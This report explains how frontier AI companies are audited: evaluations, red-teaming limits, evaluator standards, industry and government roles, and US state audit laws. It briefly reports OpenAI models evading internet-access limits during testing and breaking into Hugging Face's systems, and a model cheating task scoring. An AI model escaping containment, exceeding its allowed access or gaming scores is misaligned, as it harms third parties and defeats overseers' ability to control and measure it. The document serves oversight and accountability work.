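# Auditing frontier AI companies: how labs, universities and governments are building the frameworks

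## What an audit of a frontier AI company is

In an audit of a frontier AI company, outsiders check whether its models, safeguards and safety decisions are what the company says they are. The auditors see material the public does not, such as internal test results, unreleased models and records of who decided what. They compare their findings with a standard, which may be a law, the company's own safety policy or good practice elsewhere in the industry, and publish a conclusion. Very few such audits took place before 2026. Companies, academics, nonprofit evaluators and governments are writing the rules while the first audits are under way, and people in the field still use several basic terms loosely.

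### The basic terms, and one claim to try them on

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It learns to do this from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by hand. Products such as chatbots combine a model with other software, including filters that block dangerous requests. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for how audits should work, includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains such models from scratch or greatly extends what an existing one can do, which excludes, for example, a bank that puts somebody else's model in its app.

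A developer might announce that its new model gives a novice no real help towards building a biological weapon. That could be true because the model lacks the ability to help, or because its safeguards stop it from doing so.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a battery of benchmarks run on an OpenAI model with the company's biology filters switched off. The model outscored every human expert on each of the knowledge benchmarks. It therefore knows a great deal of biology, which casts some doubt on the claim that it "lacks the ability", but the test did not include novices using the model.

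Studies that tested novices got different results depending on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little lab experience attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and half also had the leading models of the time, without safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

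That result supports the developer less than it appears to, because only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, far too few to detect a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not show that they had no effect, and it provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. A developer also cannot simply repeat the trial for each release, because studies this deep often do not fit commercial release cycles, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models, observed in a commentary on the trial.

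Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often in collaboration with its developer, according to the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute. To test the novice claim, a red team would try to coax dangerous instructions out of the product with its filters on. One success would disprove a claim that the safeguards always hold, but failure is harder to interpret because its significance depends on the number of attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every hundred attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of exposing it; if it does so once in a million, the same confidence takes about three million attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derived a formal limit of this kind that applies to both adaptive red-teaming and benchmarks. Kaur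 then checked eight sets of tests against it and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, a category that includes biological weapons.

Evaluators can also test safeguards with a fixed list of prompts. This is less inventive than red-teaming, but the results are easier to compare across models. When SecureBio ran such a test after the limited release of the same OpenAI model, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best performers.

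A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about the dangers its models pose. An outside reviewer checks whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusion. The reviewer might ask who counts as a novice and how much time and money the developer assumes a novice has, whether testers switched off the model's refusals before measuring its ability, or whether the developer relies on one small trial that only nine people finished. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, reading the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Such reviews are limited because the reviewer works mostly from evidence the company chose and assembled.

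An audit extends to the company itself. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors of the novice claim would want to know:

- whether the model that the company tested is the model that it sells
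- whether the filters actually run in the live product, and whether staff use a version without them
- how well the company guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could retrain it to stop refusing
- whether anyone overruled the safety team on the way to release

Auditors would also need a standard to judge the company against, because a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety" could pass a check of truthfulness alone. A clean audit would give outsiders good reason to believe that the company properly tested whether the model could help a novice, reported the results honestly and acted on them, though it would not prove that the model is useless to a novice.

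The line between a review and an audit is blurry in practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an audit broadly enough to include a company's formal review of itself, which makes the definition of little use to someone who doubts the company.

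### Why companies cannot simply publish everything

Some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), sorts the results of biology tests into three groups. Developers should generally publish the research question, the broad method, the headline findings and the study's limitations. They should share detailed accounts of how an attack might unfold only within trusted networks of experts. They should share specific weaknesses in a named model only with the people who can fix them, at least until the weaknesses are fixed.

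This is sensible up to a point, but the Forum is an industry body, and secrecy would hide its own members' failures. The Forum notes that some experts argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, as in the novice claim. Outsiders have more need to check such a claim, and the results should contain less that could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but think it falls far short of explaining why companies publish so little. They propose letting auditors read the full version and state publicly whether the cuts were reasonable.

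The other problem is that, without an audit, companies judge their own work. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI assessed the model's hacking ability against a "Critical" threshold it had written itself, using a mix of tests it had put together. The assessment may well have been right, but outsiders had no good way of knowing, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe how this conflict affects staff: deadlines push safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves. They point to Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees certify much of the plane, and in an internal survey 39% of those employees reported "undue pressure" from management.

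Aviation differs from AI, and a bad record in other industries doesn't show that AI companies misreport. But there is some direct evidence that outside testers help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

### Financial audit and product testing

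Financial audit is the closer precedent. An outside accountant reads a company's confidential books and gives an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the books. The accountant checks both the published accounts and the internal controls meant to keep them accurate. Brundage and colleagues suggest treating system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, like the accounts, and safety and security measures like the internal controls.

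Financial auditing, the precedent for AI audits, has known weaknesses. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting before the company collapsed in scandal. Accountants also promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception, yet the public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud. Anyone who commissions an AI audit should expect the same misunderstanding.

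In product testing, by contrast, a laboratory tests an appliance against a written safety standard and, if it passes, lets the manufacturer print a mark on it. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, manufacturers can declare many products safe themselves if they keep the test records and accept legal responsibility, but high-risk products need an accredited outside assessor. This approach is attractive for AI because buyers understand a mark, and demand for it funds the laboratories. But an appliance stays the same after the test, while AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Much of the risk also lies in the company's conduct, which a laboratory can't test.

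### Outside checks as they stood in December 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and concluded that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist. They examined seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale together with independence. Where they found no published literature, they relied on their own experience. Many of them work for evaluators, so they have an interest in wider access and know first-hand what developers have refused.

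Companies reported outside evaluations inconsistently. Some system cards named the evaluators, while others mentioned them only in general terms, usually with little about their methods. Google DeepMind often referred to outside testing without naming the testers.

Most evaluators had only black-box access: they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes before answering, was rare, as was white-box access, which covers the whole model, including its weights. The government institutes and a few nonprofits had somewhat deeper access in pilots. Tight query limits hampered even black-box work, as did developers who updated the model halfway through a test, which invalidated the earlier results.

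Audits were less rigorous mostly because evaluators lacked time. They rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, and they had a fraction of the developers' staff and computing power. Time was still short in 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four, although under the evaluators' own voluntary standard 20 or more are often necessary.

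Assessments were hardly standardised. Evaluators and developers negotiated confidential contracts case by case, so outsiders could seldom see who had controlled the scope of an assessment or the right to publish its findings. There was also no continuous monitoring. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and developers often changed their systems afterwards without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

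The scope was also narrow. Assessors with non-public information focused on models, mainly on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. They rarely examined a company's governance or its internal use of its own models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

Participation was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The survey identified no outside testing of a Chinese model before release, and it put the specialist workforce at probably a few hundred people worldwide. Those specialists depended on developers' goodwill for further access, and sometimes for money, which gave them a reason not to publish unfavorable findings.

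### Why audits became urgent in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, connect this and similar incidents to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment. Outside evaluators had hardly looked at either, because most still tested models through an external interface. A three-week pilot at Anthropic that March had suggested what they were missing: a single METR employee, working with access to the company's monitoring systems, found several unknown vulnerabilities. In the autumn the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit evaluators with employee-like access, and executives of six companies signed a White House document that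 promised work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. There was still no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

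## Who writes the audit frameworks and what each party contributes

Four documents cover parts of what an agreed standard would need. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe a whole auditing system. A group of evaluators wrote AEF-1, a standard for the terms between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. The companies' industry body has explained what its members use outside assessors for, and OpenAI has published advice on how evaluators should run and report their tests. None has legal force, so each binds only those who choose to follow it or write it into a contract.

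### *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and 47 co-authors published their proposal in January 2026. About a quarter of them list a university or university centre, including Oxford, Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and Yale. Most of the others work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research or for policy institutes, and a few for businesses that could profit from a market in audits, such as the testing company UL Solutions. None lists a frontier developer as an employer, but according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, former OpenAI staff founded AVERI, the institute that Brundage runs.

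The university affiliations listed on the proposal don't mean that Oxford or MIT has endorsed it, because no author speaks for an employer. Only Brundage, the corresponding author, endorses every claim.

Many of the group's proposals would shift control of an audit away from the company. Auditors would choose their own tests and criteria, and could change the scope as problems came up. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving in either direction between industry and auditing would have to observe a cooling-off period. The company would get a structured chance to correct factual errors. Published conclusions would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stopped being true.

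Companies could adopt some of these proposals on their own, but others need governments. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits part of public procurement, protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and set up a body to oversee auditors.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR describes as an industry group. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, works for the nonprofit evaluator Transluce and also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. METR staff contributed to AEF-1 too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), so evaluators played a large part in writing the rules that apply to them.

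AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist. The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a stake held in the evaluator by one of the company's competitors, or staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor. By September 2026, Transluce, METR and SecureBio had begun using the standard. A company that dislikes the conditions can still choose an evaluator that doesn't apply them.

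In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found large gaps in the conflict-of-interest clauses. The employment question covers only staff who work for the company while they evaluate it, so it misses people who left the company last month, have just finished a consulting job there or are holding an offer. The equivalent questions at scientific journals usually cover several years, such as the previous 48 months at *PNAS*.

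Two real cases support Bak-Coleman's point. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company in November 2026, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR seems to have disclosed those talks itself, so the team wasn't hiding them, but the employment question did not cover them. In the other case, a former OpenAI data scientist worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist didn't mention his earlier job, although METR had announced it when hiring him.

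The ban on control has a similar gap because it covers the company under evaluation but not its rivals. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

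The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few words. Bak-Coleman's complaint about future access is harder to fix, because evaluators can still hope to be invited back even if they fill in a disclosure form.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. The letter has over 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford and Cambridge, all in a personal capacity. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier companies, a direct line to the board, and funding that continues even if their report is critical. They also want each company to bring in several organisations and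 let them say in public where they disagree. That last condition may be the most useful for readers, who otherwise see one team's judgement and can't tell how much it depends on the team.

### The companies' two documents

The companies' joint contribution is the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which came out in August of that year as the fourth in a series called *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum gives outside assessors three functions:

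- **Confirmation** means checking the company's own work. For the claim about novices and biological weapons, an assessor might rerun the company's biology tests, ask whether they measure the right skills, or check whether the conclusion follows from the results.
- **Robustness** means testing the same claim by other methods. Assessors might design their own biology tests or try to break through the model's safeguards.
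- **Supplementation** means lending the company expertise or extra hands, as when a biosecurity specialist helps to design its internal tests.

Anyone commissioning an audit should keep supplementation separate from the rest. The Forum describes it as less about judging safety claims, and a specialist who helped design a test is badly placed to judge its quality later.

The report acknowledges the limits of each method. It notes, for instance, that documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work but reveal little about how they perform under stress. But it leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, and it says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". The evaluators' open letter asks for the same access that a company's own highly privileged employees have, and it is hard to see how one contract could satisfy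 both. The Forum even allows a company's own staff to carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original testing, which may be good internal practice but isn't an outside check.

The Forum presents the report as an account of practices that its members use or are considering, and the report does not bind them. The Forum says that prescribed standards do not yet exist. The report does not cover wider auditing or legal compliance.

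OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is narrower and more technical. Its main advice is that evaluators should state which claim a test supports: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or whether its safeguards hold. They should also describe the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. Results can change with a different harness or a bigger computing budget, or if the model finds a way to cheat the scoring. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours when it stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

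This is good advice, and an auditor could use OpenAI's list of what to report almost unchanged. Most of the work falls on the evaluators, however. OpenAI promises guidance on getting the best performance out of its models and, where evaluators need it, access to the models' written reasoning. METR and Apollo have had this access since GPT-5. The playbook does not cover who chooses the evaluator, who pays or who controls publication.

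OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. A stronger harness tends to bring out more of a model's dangerous abilities, so using Codex in safety tests doesn't necessarily make OpenAI's models look better. OpenAI suggests Codex for comparing different companies' models too, and a rival could reasonably ask whether it favours OpenAI's.

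### Governments

Governments supply testers who don't depend on AI companies for their income and who know about national security threats that companies may not understand. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. OpenAI describes itself in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) as one of the first companies to reach voluntary agreements with both the US and UK bodies.

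According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), both governments' testers received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during development) as well as the candidates for final release. The American testers examined o3's abilities in hacking and biology. OpenAI's work with the Americans has since expanded to include the security of its products. But a company that doesn't want government testers can decline to sign an agreement.

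The American body was called the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, CAISI by September 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. Anyone looking for its documents will need all three names. The latest change fits an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is still part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, and still tests frontier models and writes guidance.

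It has become less clear whom the centre answers to. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request gives outsiders a reason to ask whether political staff can influence what the centre finds or publishes, even if it doesn't change any test result. The White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared that September, so outside auditors could not hold companies to it.

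NIST also runs a consortium in which outsiders help with its work. OpenAI and METR both say they belong to it, so a company and one of its evaluators can comment on the same drafts. One of the consortium's task groups gave feedback on ten voluntary practices, published in October 2026, for incidents in which AI agents break out of their operators' controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices include using independent external auditors.

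Some of the government's test methods come from private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, under a partnership with the American centre. Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI, so AI developers are its natural customers. A government label on a test therefore doesn't guarantee that its makers have no stake in the industry, though such a stake doesn't make the questions bad.

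The British body changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It also helps pay for testing outside government, since METR lists it among its funders. Its counterparts in other countries have started to write advice for evaluators. In a collection from the British institute, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods as fully as possible while holding back dangerous details, and the French institute suggests how to set priorities when time, computing power and access are short.

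### Universities

Academics have contributed a good deal to these frameworks, mostly as individuals rather than on behalf of their universities. They co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the open letter on embedded evaluators. In October 2024, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a workshop with the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, where staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft spoke, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Many speakers wanted legal protection for outside evaluators and more standardised tests, and *Frontier AI Auditing* takes up both ideas. Universities also supply staff. Patricia Paskov gave an Oxford affiliation on that paper in January 2026 and was AVERI's director of standards by September.

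None of this involves a university agreeing to audit a company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had signed Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside assessors under its new programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None is a university, and neither the Frontier Model Forum's report nor OpenAI's playbook gives universities a role of their own. Universities may have formal agreements that are not public, since companies keep many evaluation contracts confidential. A commissioner who wants a university as auditor will probably still have to draft the terms from scratch.

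Academics also depend on the companies they study. Developers decide who may use their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Thorough tests of the newest models are also expensive, and research grants do not always cover them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that academics without such funding may end up testing older models on free accounts, leaving serious evaluation to a few rich labs with close ties to industry. It does not estimate the effect of better funding. Still, a lack of money seems easier to fix than a lack of permission, because funders can't make a company give its critics access.

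### Companies as authors of their own rules

The companies' influence extends beyond their own documents. NIST proposed to write a first draft of an international standard for testing AI and then hand it to standards bodies, where NIST would have no more say than any other contributor. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the companies' Frontier Model Forum, asked for an appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models and referred NIST to the Forum's own reports for the practices it should cover. One of these was the report on third-party assessment, which the Forum had presented as a description of what its members do. If NIST accepted the suggestion, the standard could treat what those members already do as good practice.

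That was only a request, and NIST planned a general document without detailed instructions on methods. But the companies can influence standards in other ways. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company takes part in the international standards committee on AI and in NIST's consortium. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that assessors can apply. OpenAI could therefore help shape a rule at nearly every stage before an assessor uses it to judge OpenAI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

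Companies can argue that outsiders don't know enough to write workable rules alone. The Frontier Model Forum points to internal teams' deep knowledge of their own systems, and the playbook gives an example. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a session while preserving what mattered. An outsider who didn't know this could write a sensible-looking rule that made the model seem less dangerous than it is.

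However, outsiders know things that companies don't. The UK AI Security Institute showed that a tenfold larger budget improved results on its hacking tests by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget it tried. The Forum itself accepts that companies may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. Some methods also need companies and outsiders to work together. In 2026, AVERI and the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Google to test a Gemini model on questions Google could not see, though the method still required some trust in Google, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

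There is a strong case for having companies explain how their systems work and comment on whether a rule is practical. The case for letting them decide how much safety is enough, or who audits them, is much weaker, because those decisions need less inside knowledge and the company has far more to gain from controlling them.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic held an early joint exercise without outsiders. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published what it found. The exercise drew on staff and computing power that independent evaluators usually lack. But as competitors, the companies had a motive to find fault with each other, and each also had a reason to soften its criticism because the other would be publishing too. The exercise also fell well short of an audit because it covered only the models, not how either company made its safety decisions. Asking a third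 party to rerun a sample of the tests would have made the results easier to trust.

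## Which laws and pledges call for an audit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor. The Accord is not a law. In the United States, only Illinois has passed a law requiring frontier developers to undergo audits, starting in 2028. The European Union expects outside tests of the most capable models, with exceptions. Most other measures either make companies disclose whether they used outsiders or set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

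### The White House Accord

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A White House statement in December lists SpaceX where the Accord had xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of control:

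1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

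Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it claims that a model gives novices no real help towards a biological weapon, an auditor could read the task narrowly and confirm only that the biology filter screens every request, without checking how much it misses. A stricter auditor could take the company's intention to be that novices get no dangerous help, and test for that. The Accord is compatible with both readings, so whoever drafts the contract has to pick one.

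The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and that evening the White House published several deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in a table. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the same January date.

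Auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who starts early may have little to audit against. The company might be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards that the auditor will later apply. It would be safer for the company to hire the auditor in December, finish the standards alone, and have testing start in February.

The Accord doesn't specify test methods or set a minimum for auditors' access or the amount of work they do, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It allows an "auditor or evaluator", so an organisation that only tests models might qualify even if it never looks at how the company makes decisions. Auditors report to the board committee, and the published terms don't oblige the company to show the results to the public or the government. As Stan points out, the Accord also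 sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that signs a contract on 30 December has met the deadline, whatever happens afterwards. OpenAI, which named four outside assessors in November, may have met it already.

The Accord also sets no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it to reporters as morally binding. Attendees disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

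The Accord could still lead to firmer requirements, as its signatories accepted that it might make sense to write these steps into law one day. The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the report at about 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's deadlines, so the task force will know by then whether the companies have missed any.

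Federal testing of models before release is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The White House had considered 90 days but shortened the period out of concern that the order would slow American companies down. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order also cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. New federal duties would therefore have to come from Congress.

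### California and New York require disclosure

The California, New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same definitions. Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded lab with little revenue would therefore avoid the heavier duties, however capable its models.

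All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which roughly means the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition clearly covers the claim about novices and biological weapons, but not a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice.

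California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this explanation of third-party use as a commitment in the developer's own words. When developers release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither duty requires them to hire any, so a developer could report that it used no outside evaluators for a model and still satisfy the disclosure rule.

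New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance. The 2026 amendment dropped this requirement and copied much of the rest from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California had also passed over the idea, although its own expert working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Summaries of the New York law from 2025 may still include the audit requirement.

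The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require audits, but two of its provisions are relevant to them.

A large developer must follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company writes it into that document. If the framework promises an outside evaluation before every major release and the company skips one, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

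The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. For example, if a signatory of the Accord announced that an outside auditor had approved its biosecurity controls when the auditor had looked only at something else, New York might penalize the signatory, even though the Accord has no penalty for that.

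### Illinois requires an annual audit

In early July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American law requiring audits of large frontier developers. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later.

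The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish a framework with the specified contents, follow it, issue a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To do the job properly, an auditor would therefore have to at least check whether the company had reasonable grounds for a claim such as "our model gives novices no real help towards a biological weapon".

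Developers still write their own frameworks. The Act lists the topics to cover, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, but lets each company set its own thresholds. A developer that carefully follows a lax framework could therefore pass, while a public report would describe the deviations of one that sometimes breaks a stricter framework. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance but cannot require a stricter threshold.

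The terms of the audit are much more specific than anything in the Accord:

- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must be competent, with experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that auditors read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.
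- The signed report covers deviations from the Act and the reasons for them, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The ban on financial interests would prohibit some audits for which the evaluators' own standard requires only disclosure. If Anthropic still holds the stake in Goodfire that it bought in 2025, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic under Illinois law. It could still audit OpenAI under both the law and the standard.

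The Act sets a date when developers must start retaining auditors and a deadline for publishing a finished report, but it doesn't limit how long the audit may take, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which would have revenue just over $500 million, and a negligible share for the largest. The penalty alone probably won't persuade a reluctant company to comply, but a public lawsuit over a missing safety audit might, especially if the company is about to sell shares or wants government contracts.

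Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own audit requirement if the federal standard requires independent audits that are at least roughly as demanding, along with equivalent incident reporting. The state can then hold a company that chooses the federal standard accountable for following it. The Accord looks very unlikely to qualify, because it has no rules on reporting incidents and hardly any on how to audit.

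A company hiring an auditor under the Accord this month could sensibly use the Illinois terms. They would give the auditor a clear task, and the company would find out where its records are incomplete while nobody can fine it for what the audit finds. Latham & Watkins advises starting the search for an auditor early, since ordinary accountants may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

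### California's rules for auditors

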